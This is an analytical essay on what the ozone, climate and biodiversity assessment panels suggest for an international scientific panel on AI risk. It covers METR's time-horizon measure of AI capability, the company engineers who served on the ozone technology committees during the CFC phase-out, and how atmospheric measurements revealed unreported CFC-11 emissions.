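# What ozone and biodiversity assessment panels suggest about a scientific panel on AI risk

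## What assessment panels do and why AI is hard for them to assess

An assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to judge and summarise what is known about a question, without setting policy. Governments tend to want one when a danger crosses borders and no single ministry has the expertise or the standing to tell the others how large it is. The question may be as broad as how fast the climate is warming or as narrow as whether growers of one crop can manage without one pesticide. Under a treaty, the member governments usually refer the question to the panel through a formal decision at their yearly meeting. The experts then read the published research, sometimes along with data from companies or ministries, debate how much can be concluded from it, and write a report. Most panels do little research of their own.

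Panels are supposed to inform policy without recommending it, but they can still give technical advice. This distinction is clearest in the terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises governments on replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The terms, reprinted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, state that TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". They also bar it from judging the merit of any country's plans or regulations, but allow it to make technical recommendations when governments specifically ask. So TEAP may advise that a certain refrigerant works in a certain kind of freezer, and at what cost, while governments decide whether to ban the old refrigerant and by what year. The climate panel follows a similar rule. *International Institutions for Advanced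 AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which considers the climate panel as a model for AI, notes that the panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive".

For the first review of the ozone treaty, experts wrote the reports, and a working group of governments combined them and drafted the recommendations, according to the terms on file with the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The two jobs are never completely separate. When experts report that a cheap and safe substitute exists, they have already made much of the case for a ban.

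### The Montreal Protocol and its three panels

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, are stable enough to reach it, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. According to an early meeting paper from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a 1 per cent loss of ozone might raise cases of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 per cent, and half of the plant species that scientists had examined were sensitive to the extra radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989 (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). The treaty sets a timetable for phasing out each group of chemicals and gives developing countries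 extra time. The governments that have joined it, known as the parties, make decisions at a yearly Meeting of the Parties.

The treaty's drafters expected the science and technology to change, so they required regular reviews in Article 6. The current text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of qualified experts, which must report within a year of being convened. Because the treaty requires these expert reviews on a schedule, no government has to argue for holding one.

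Four panels did the first round. In 1990 the parties merged the technical and the economic panel into TEAP, which left the three that exist today:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the atmospheric science around it, including the links between ozone and climate. Hundreds of scientists contribute.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss does to human health and the environment. Its members work mainly in photobiology and photochemistry, the study of how light acts on living things and on chemicals.
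- TEAP covers substitutes and alternative technologies, the production, consumption and emissions of the controlled chemicals, and possible alternatives for uses that the parties have exempted from a ban.

The full assessments have come out every few years since 1989. TEAP also writes a progress report every year, as the archived United Nations page *Assessment Panels* notes, and takes on questions as the parties raise them. It is the most instructive of the three panels for AI because it assesses an industry's technology and some of its members come from that industry.

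### The climate and biodiversity panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known and largest assessment panel. One recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the experts weigh the evidence and write the report. Governments approve the summary line by line, and any change they propose must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

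The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature and divides it between governments and experts in a similar way. Oweke says its assessment cycle takes three years. Early on, IPBES wrote a "conceptual framework", a shared vocabulary that lets ecologists, economists and others combine findings that would not otherwise fit together. Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI panel might need one too.

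Long assessment cycles leave time for several rounds of review, which catch errors, and for governments to agree to a summary, which they cannot easily disown later. But this arrangement depends on a large body of evidence that outsiders can examine and a subject that will look much the same when the report comes out. The ozone, climate and biodiversity panels could mostly take these two conditions for granted, whereas AI meets neither well.

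### Companies hold the key evidence

Much of what an assessor would want to know about the most capable AI models is in the files of the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The training data would help show whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. Internal test results, including those the company chose not to publish, show what it found when it looked for dangerous abilities. Unreleased models may be well ahead of anything the public can try. Incident logs record when a system did something it should not have, and usage data show what people do with it, which can differ a good deal from what a laboratory test would suggest.

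A climate scientist who doubts a temperature series can often check it against other instruments, but an AI researcher has fewer alternatives when a company refuses access to its models. Ho and colleagues pointed out that companies may restrict access to stop competitors from imitating their models, and those restrictions also affect independent researchers. In 2023, Ho and colleagues also found relatively little scientific research on the risks of advanced AI. The literature has grown since, but industry funds much of AI research, and Oweke argues that this funding shifts the field towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. A panel that only summarises published work will reproduce that bias.

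Even outside evidence depends on the companies. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and the computing credits to run them. In November 2026 it estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the estimate rests on Anthropic's own benchmark scores, and METR thought that AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The published study was heavily redacted, so readers outside the company can see only part of the grounds for its conclusion.

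### The subject changes within months

METR also produces the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving, the time horizon. The time horizon rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it is hard to tell from raw benchmark scores how well a system does practical work.

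The method has three steps. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and times them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks several times each. Finally it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the system's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is exactly one half, and that value h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

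In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, which is the time Article 6 allows an ozone panel to report, and about a thousandfold over a three-year IPBES cycle. This extrapolation shows how little a panel could safely assume about the systems in use on the day its report is published, though it should not be read as a forecast.

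Specialists also have trouble keeping up. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By 5 March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from roughly five for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The November figure, which comes from a different set of tasks, exceeded her 24-hour forecast six weeks before the end of the year.

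People often misread the time horizon, and a panel could easily do the same. It measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI system can work alone; systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do any job for a working day. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, who lacks an experienced employee's background. A 50 per cent chance of success also does not make a task safe to hand over. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors observed that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. He also reported horizons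 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by sight.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test the model properly. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

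The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside re-analysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times within their uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate still depends on the tasks. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, and its estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. A panel would do better to report the trend, with its date and task set, than to rely on one model's score.

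Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may also be a poor guide to progress on work that takes judgment. As part of its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

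*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the extrapolation infers horizons from a different index, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements. But the companies hold the evidence that could settle the matter, and they choose how much of it outsiders see.

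### Four questions for any panel

Four questions make it possible to compare panels as different as these.

The people who understand a technology best often work for the firms that sell it. A panel without them would know less, but including them would make it somewhat less independent, or at least make it look that way.

**How does the panel handle its members' interests?** Panels usually use disclosure and recusal. Disclosure is an expert's written statement of jobs, holdings, funding and other interests that bear on the work. Recusal keeps an expert with a conflict of interest out of some part of the work. Both matter more when industry takes part in the panel.

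A panel's data may come from published research, from measurements that anyone can repeat, or from figures that companies share in confidence. In the last case, the panel also needs a way to check that the figures are right.

Faster assessments usually get less review. The UN's new AI panel, made up of 40 experts, is to report every year and may issue short thematic briefs in between. Oweke notes that these briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

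## Company engineers on the ozone panel during the CFC phase-out

A decade before governments set up the ozone panels, the United States sought estimates of how far industry could cut its use of CFCs, and those it received turned out to be much too low. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sponsor research on the ozone layer and to regulate dangerous effects on it. A year later the government banned CFCs as propellants in aerosol cans, but industry still used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and as solvents. EPA paid the Rand Corporation, a research institute, to study the economics of controlling these uses. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences worked on alternatives to CFCs, and the Academy published *Protection against depletion of stratospheric ozone by chlorofluorocarbons* (1979).

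Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent, whatever the price, and the Academy put the limit at 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, reports these figures in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Expert opinion varied widely at the time, Parson writes, yet both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut companies' claims, so they could not show that such cuts were feasible.

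Rand's analysts judged CFC controls by the technology of the day, according to Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981). They concluded that no technical standard would affect car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. Even if EPA imposed every feasible standard, CFC use would still grow, though more slowly. In a later Rand study, *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (1982), Mooz, Dole and colleagues examined about 100 methods and found nine that the country could adopt without serious economic damage. Together these would cut emissions by about a third.

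Both of the original studies surveyed and interviewed companies, and a few industry experts also took part in the Academy's work. The ozone panel later had company engineers help write its assessments, which gave them different incentives. A company that answers a survey about a possible regulation knows that a pessimistic answer may help prevent the regulation, and no competitor sees what it wrote. The analyst who reads the answer usually can't tell whether the company's engineers tried a substitute and failed or never tried one. Surveys also collect each company's knowledge separately, so nobody discovers that a method one company rejected would work with another's equipment. An engineer who helps write an assessment has to defend the same estimate to people who do the same job elsewhere.

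In 1989 a panel that drew heavily on such engineers concluded that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs then under control by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000, according to the *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) that the United Nations Environment Programme prepared for governments. The old and new figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1989 estimate covered the whole world, including countries that still used CFCs in aerosols, the easiest use to replace. It also allowed industry eleven years and relied on chemicals that were not yet on sale. But the panel did find ways to cut CFC use where Rand had found none. For example, it expected CFCs to be almost gone by 1995 from foams, which include building insulation.

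### Recruiting from industry

Government experts meeting in The Hague in October 1988 set up the first four panels. Victor Buxton of Canada and Stephen Andersen of the United States chaired the Technology Review Panel, TEAP's forerunner. According to UNEP, 110 experts from 22 countries wrote its report and even more reviewed it.

Five committees under the panel did most of the work, each covering one type of use: refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, solvents, aerosols and sterilants, and halons (bromine-containing gases that put out fires). The panel's final report, UNEP's *Technical Progress on Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1989), is a summary based mainly on what these committees supplied.

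The organisers worked in a hurry, and governments mostly let them choose participants and write reports on their own. Parson thinks this independence made the panels much more effective. The technology panel's organisers soon decided that companies had most of the expertise they needed, and they made it easy for people from companies to join. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) write in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that Andersen searched the world for engineers, scientists and business leaders willing to volunteer. Andersen co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a founder's account of his own project, and its tone is celebratory.

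Most participants came from companies that used CFCs. Others came from trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. The organisers at first excluded experts from the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators distrusted firms with a long record of obstruction. They reversed this contentious decision in 1990, after the first assessment, so the panel that found a 95 per cent cut feasible included CFC users but no producers.

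The rules have since become more detailed. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012, gives TEAP 18 to 22 members: two or three co-chairs, the two co-chairs of each technical options committee, and two to four senior experts for subjects the others do not cover. Each committee has about 20 members. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its other members in consultation with TEAP. About half the members should come from developing countries. Nobody who currently represents a government under the treaty may serve.

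Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government, a company or anyone else. Many have an employer with a stake in the findings, so the 2012 decision also contains rules on disclosure and recusal. The committees work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views. Observers cannot attend the meetings, and drafts stay within the group. Before sending a committee's finished report to governments, TEAP can add comments but cannot rewrite the findings.

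Governments cannot rewrite the ozone panel's reports, unlike the climate panel's summaries. Jack Schick, a former US climate negotiator, pointed this out in a 2016 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center that recommended a similar panel for climate policy.

Companies still take part. The *FSTOC 2022 Assessment*, by the committee that now covers halons and their replacements, lists consulting experts from the chemical companies Chemours and 3M and from the aircraft maker Embraer.

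### How a committee reached an estimate

A committee began by dividing its sector into applications. The solvents committee had to do this because no single alternative could replace CFC-113, the main CFC solvent, in every use. One factory might wash its circuit boards in water, another might use an alcohol, and a third might change its soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Teams of experts therefore looked at particular technologies in particular applications.

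The organisers wanted members with different commercial interests but enough shared knowledge that several of them could judge any claim. They balanced members who had an interest in one technical option with advocates of others. The panel also had a balance between companies that made alternatives to CFCs, which would all gain from a fast transition, and companies that had to buy the alternatives, which would bear the cost if it went too fast.

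The members then shared what they knew about each option. The committees' antitrust protection mattered because competitors who meet to discuss their products and timetables can break competition law. Members also questioned one another's claims. If a supplier said that its cleaning fluid would suit any electronics plant, for instance, an engineer from such a plant might reply that it left a residue on one type of board. The supplier would then have to produce test results or narrow the claim. Both would learn something new, which is one reason a committee could learn more by meeting than through a survey.

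The committee finally had to state how far industry could cut its use of a chemical, by what year and on what conditions. The text then went to outside reviewers, and the panel condensed the five committee reports into one. At a meeting in Nairobi that opened in late August 1989, the chairs presented the main findings to governments and answered their questions, according to UNEP's *Final Report* of the meeting.

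Many of the conditions concerned two families of substitutes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are close relatives of CFCs that do less harm to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, although many are strong greenhouse gases. The UNEP synthesis gives these estimates for each sector:

| Use | Feasible reduction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning (25% of CFC use) | New designs already possible in many applications; full replacement of old equipment in 15 to 20 years | Working life of existing equipment, especially in cars |
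| Foams (25%) | 60–70% by 1993, nearly all by 1995 | Supply of new HCFCs |
| Solvents (CFC-113, 16%) | All by 2000 | Only partly dependent on HCFCs |
| Aerosol propellants | Phase-out possible with existing options | Exceptions for some medical products and minor uses |
| Halons | 50–60% by 1997 | Halons kept for essential uses, existing stock well managed |

The overall estimate of 95 to 98 per cent assumed that the HCFCs and HFCs then in testing would prove acceptable and reach the market. The report acknowledged that final toxicity results were at least two years away. It also estimated that by 2000 HCFCs would take over up to 30 per cent of the existing CFC market and HFCs another 10 per cent. Changes to products and processes would account for the remaining 60 per cent. The companies that used CFCs had a strong reason to look for those changes, while chemical producers had little, because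 the changes would bring them no sales.

### Electronics solvents

CFC-113 looked like one of the hardest chemicals to replace. Electronics companies used it to remove flux, the residue that soldering leaves on circuit boards, and argued that modern manufacturing could not do without it. Chemical companies agreed that it would be harder to replace than the main refrigerants and foaming agents. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. At first the electronics industry waited for chemical companies to find a replacement and hoped that governments would allow plenty of time, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), a study of corporate influence on the treaty.

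In 1988 the telecommunications company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. Other companies developed similar cleaners or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. In 1989 the solvents committee, which Andersen chaired, reported that industry could phase out every solvent use of CFC-113 by 2000 through a "myriad of options".

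Almost all the major electronics companies committed to stop using CFCs by 1995, and by 1991 some plants had already cut their use by 95 per cent from the 1987 level. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by 54 per cent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

The committee can't take credit for all of this, since AT&T and Petroferm had announced their cleaner before the committee reported. Falkner attributes the speed mainly to the nature of the electronics business, where the solvent made up a tiny part of a finished product's value, and companies had no close ties to the chemical industry and were used to changing their methods quickly. But the committee could tell governments whether the whole industry could switch, which they couldn't learn from a discovery in one company's laboratory.

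By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, the technology panel had concluded that industry could eliminate 90 to 95 per cent of its use of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000. Producers of methyl chloroform, another solvent, lobbied at the meeting to keep it out of the treaty. They failed, and Falkner thinks the progress in electronics had weakened their case.

### Halons

In 1989 no substitute chemical matched halons, which put out fires without soaking the room. Owners of computer centres and telephone exchanges relied on them. The halons committee, chaired by Gary Taylor of Canada, therefore asked how many of these rooms needed halon, and concluded that many did not. It estimated that consumption could fall by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997 if owners kept halons for essential uses and looked after the gas already in their equipment. The committee was much more cautious about deeper cuts,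 and the UNEP synthesis warned that beyond a cut of 60 to 80 per cent, governments might have to choose between harming the ozone layer and accepting a higher risk of fire.

According to a history of halons from the US National Academies, the committee was the catalyst for the changes that followed. Computer manufacturers confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, contrary to halon advertisements. Insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings with other kinds of fire protection. Telecommunications companies reduced their need for halon by changing their cable materials. These changes required no new chemical, but several industries had to admit that an expensive precaution was often unnecessary, and no single company had much reason to admit it first.

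In 1992 the parties agreed to end halon production in developed countries by 1994. The committee had thought a cut of about half was feasible by 1997. Some countries and companies applied for exemptions. A later UNEP paper reports that the panel reviewed the applications and found that stockpiled and recycled halon could supply the essential uses, so no exemptions were needed for 1994. Existing halon stayed in use after production ended.

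The solvent and halon estimates both proved too cautious, which fits Parson's view that TEAP's judgements were usually accurate or somewhat conservative. One possible reason is that company engineers protected their employers with a margin of safety. Another is that careful engineers vouch only for what they have seen working. A third, from Parson, is that a technology assessment can change what it assesses, which a report on the state of the atmosphere cannot do directly. Committee members went back to their industries and persuaded others to try the new methods, and the estimate was soon out of date because people had acted on it.

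### Why companies sent good engineers

Companies do not normally lend their best people to a body whose advice may lead to tighter regulation of their products. Parson argues that they did so for TEAP because they needed help replacing CFCs. In 1987 the parties had agreed to halve CFC use, and many people were already calling for deeper cuts. Companies in countries like the United States, which had given up CFC aerosols years before, could no longer make the easiest cut. They had to find replacements in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and a committee could bring more expertise to one of these problems than even the largest company had on staff.

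Members also learned early which uses would be hard to convert and which technologies were winning, and they could use this knowledge to win sales. The chance to work with the best people in their field, most of whom worked for rival companies, drew engineers too. This attraction grew with the panel's reputation, because good engineers wanted to join a group that already had good engineers.

Parson draws three conditions from the case. The problem has to be too hard for one organisation but narrow enough for a group to solve. The members need enough shared expertise to test one another's claims, and commercial interests different enough to want to. Each company must have something to gain, but not so much that it spends its time manoeuvring against the others.

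He also describes how the method fails. When companies believed they could still block new controls, they sent less serious people and the reports were technically weak. When a judgement was likely to make or ruin particular companies, members held back what they knew. The best-known problem case was methyl bromide, a pesticide whose users kept resisting its ban with the support of powerful governments, as the sociologist Brian Gareau has described.

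The committees meet in private, so outsiders can compare their forecasts with what happened but cannot easily check Parson's account of how rivals restrained one another. Parson also wrote the essay to recommend the same method for climate change, and at times it reads like advocacy for the panel.

### Regulation, profits and publicity

The panel may have succeeded more because of binding regulation than because of its design. Parson himself says companies took part because they needed to meet regulations. The Rand and Academy studies addressed a similar question when no binding cut was in prospect, and they produced cautious answers. If the 1987 treaty explains the difference, a well-designed panel without such a treaty would probably do little better than Rand did.

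But regulation cannot explain why some industries moved much faster than others under the same treaty. While electronics companies were giving up CFC-113, use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Falkner attributes the difference mostly to business strategy. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant.

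Falkner gives the chemical producers a larger role than Parson does. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986, before there was a treaty. In March 1988, shortly after a NASA panel published new evidence of ozone loss, it endorsed a complete phase-out. The German producer Hoechst followed in December and by April 1989 had set itself a target of 1995. The technology panel reported after all of this, and in Falkner's view it confirmed "what industry insiders had known for some time".

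The producers also expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont spent more than $30 million researching them in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, so it had little to lose by abandoning them.

The dates show that the panel did not start the move to a phase-out, but not that it was redundant. A producer's announcement that it would stop making CFCs by a given year gave governments little information about whether a foam factory or a dry cleaner could manage without them. Companies that used CFCs were still insisting that the 1987 limits were enough, and the committees had the detailed information needed to answer them.

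The profit motive explains more about what replaced CFCs. Producers had invested in HCFCs and wanted to sell them for as long as possible. In London in 1990, the parties set only a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2020 if possible and by 2040 at the latest. In 1992 they agreed on binding limits, with exemptions until 2030. In 1995 TEAP advised that a phase-out by 2015 was technically possible but would be unjustifiably expensive, because existing air conditioners and refrigeration equipment would last well beyond that date. The parties settled on 2020, plus ten more years to service old equipment. Environmental groups complained that the decision served industry. By then the producers' experts had been eligible to join the panel for five years. That may have affected the advice, but the cost of scrapping working equipment was real, and Falkner does not trace the finding to any member's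 influence.

Household refrigerators give better grounds for suspicion. By 1992 engineers had developed refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which do no harm to the ozone layer and little harm to the climate, but the manufacturers had rejected them. That year the campaign group Greenpeace found a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, that was willing to build ten as a trial. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household market. They did not catch on in North America, partly because of safety regulations.

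This case suggests a limit to Parson's account of how rivals check one another. Members with competing products will attack each other's exaggerations, but they have no reason to attack an assumption that suits them all. In refrigeration, the equipment makers and the chemical companies both preferred a new fluorinated gas, an HFC, to a redesign around hydrocarbons. Someone outside both industries had to build the alternative. HFCs are such strong greenhouse gases that the parties had to agree in 2016 to phase them down as well.

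Public pressure also mattered, most clearly in consumer products. European aerosol makers first planned to switch from CFCs to an HCFC. Then a few companies, including Johnson Wax, began to advertise "ozone friendly" cans, and within two years of the treaty the rest of the industry had moved to hydrocarbons. The effect of public pressure on Hoechst was less obvious. It decided to give up CFCs well before Greenpeace's campaign peaked in the summer of 1989, when activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant. But its managers did not want more bad publicity over a business that made up only half a per cent of turnover.

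These accounts are all compatible with Parson's. The treaty gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and the prospect of new sales or bad publicity made some of them look sooner. The committees then worked out which substitutes would work for which uses and by when. They did this best in sectors such as solvents, where the users had little to lose by abandoning the chemical companies' products.

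### The question the engineers had to answer

The scientific panel, not the company engineers, was asked whether CFCs were dangerous. For that panel, 136 scientists from 25 countries wrote or reviewed the 1989 report. They found strong evidence that man-made chlorine and bromine compounds were mainly responsible for the ozone hole over Antarctica. The technology committees and the companies that supplied their members could take the danger as given because the parties had already committed to cuts.

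This division of labour did much to make the engineers' advice reliable. Once the law required a company to give up half its CFCs, an honest answer about substitutes was worth much more money to it than one about the danger, which might have lost it a market. When scientists first linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, the companies that made and used them tried to discredit the hypothesis, and most kept doing so into the mid-1980s. Some of the same companies later sent engineers to TEAP.

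The ozone case is therefore good evidence that people from industry can advise governments well on replacing a product under a binding phase-out, if the panel also includes competitors and customers who can contradict them. It gives no reason to think they would have judged the product's dangers equally well.

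## Checking producers' confidential data against measurements of the air

If an engineer on a technical options committee exaggerated what a cleaning fluid could do, a competitor would soon challenge the claim. Competitors couldn't check production figures in the same way, because each company kept its output secret to stop rivals from working out its market share and spare capacity. But the ozone bodies needed to know how much of each chemical the world was making, at first to predict the damage and later to see whether governments were keeping to the treaty. Governments supplied national totals, and the large producers supplied their combined total.

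### Who collected the figures

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires each government to send the treaty's Ozone Secretariat yearly statistics on the controlled chemicals its country produces, imports and exports. Companies report to their government, which adds up their figures. The Secretariat then tells the parties how well governments have met this requirement, as it did for their 2004 meeting, but a government can meet it even if its figures are wrong.

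The producers' survey is older than the treaty. It covered CFC-11, used mainly in foams and aerosols, and CFC-12, used mainly in refrigerators and aerosols. The Chemical Manufacturers Association described the method in *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), which it submitted to a United Nations committee on the ozone layer. Twenty companies, including DuPont and Hoechst, sent completed questionnaires straight to a firm of accountants, Alexander Grant & Company, which published only totals by year, type of use and hemisphere. A company that subtracted its own output from the total would learn only the others' combined output.

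The accountants kept the companies' data confidential, but they stated in their covering letter that they had not tried to verify the questionnaires. The survey's margin of error, just over 1 per cent for all the CFC-11 that the companies had made since 1931, is based on each company's estimate of its own error. The accountants combined these estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that the errors are unrelated. If several companies had the same reason to report too little, their errors would add up rather than partly cancel out.

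The survey also excluded CFCs that factories used up in making other chemicals or plastics. Soviet producers did not take part, so the compilers took published Soviet figures for 1968 to 1975, which showed growth of 18 per cent a year, and assumed the same growth rate before and after. They assumed that Eastern Europe produced 15 per cent as much as the Soviet Union and that China produced none. By 1981, production estimated from these assumptions made up about 7 per cent of the estimated world total for CFC-11 and more than a fifth for CFC-12.

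Soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, 15 large producers set up a joint research programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which continued to publish the pooled figures. Its table for CFC-11 appears in *Production and Atmospheric Release*, on the website of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The table repeats the earlier survey's figure for 1981 and continues to 2000. Production peaked at 382,100 tonnes in 1987 and had fallen to 9,900 by 2000. The table still covers only the companies that reported, and it stops ten years before developing countries had to end production.

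AFEAS also used the sales figures to estimate how much gas reached the air. An aerosol can releases its CFC within a year or two. Insulating foam holds the gas in closed bubbles and leaks it for decades. AFEAS put the rate at 3.66 per cent of the remaining gas a year. The CFC still inside foams and equipment is called the bank. With production figures and leak rates, anyone could predict emissions and compare the prediction with measurements of the air.

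### A decline that slowed down

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. By 2010 the world was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for any use that would release it. The chemical was still leaking from existing products, but the amount left in them was shrinking, so emissions should have fallen every year.

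The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling when they made this discovery, only more slowly than before. The reasoning works like a bathtub with the drain open. If the water level drops more slowly and the drain has not changed, someone must have turned on a tap. In symbols,

dB/dt = E − B/τ

where B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, E is yearly emissions and τ is the average time the gas survives before sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years, so natural destruction removes about 1.7 per cent of the gas a year. With no emissions at all, the concentration would fall at that rate.

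The ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel later reviewed the case in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The report found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by an average of 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012 and 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018. Emissions must therefore have replaced about 0.9 per cent of the gas a year in the first period and 1.2 per cent in the second, an increase of a third. Because the air held about 6 per cent less CFC-11 by the second period, emissions in tonnes rose by only about a quarter.

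This rough sum agrees with the published result. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

But less CFC-11 might have been reaching the stratosphere, where it breaks down. Its concentration near the ground would then have fallen more slowly even with no new emissions. The team put actual weather data into more detailed models and found that such changes could account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere, and air takes time to cross the equator, so new emissions should widen the gap in concentration between north and south. The measured gap had grown by 50 per cent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that growth.

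A third clue came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives polluted air from Asia in autumn. Levels of two other industrial gases had risen and fallen together there since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them, and the air that carried all three gases had passed over eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who did not take part in the study, called this "rogue production" in an article by the Associated Press (2018). Old foam was the obvious innocent explanation, but the bank would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier to produce these emissions. Emissions from the demolition of old buildings should also have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American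 emissions had fallen.

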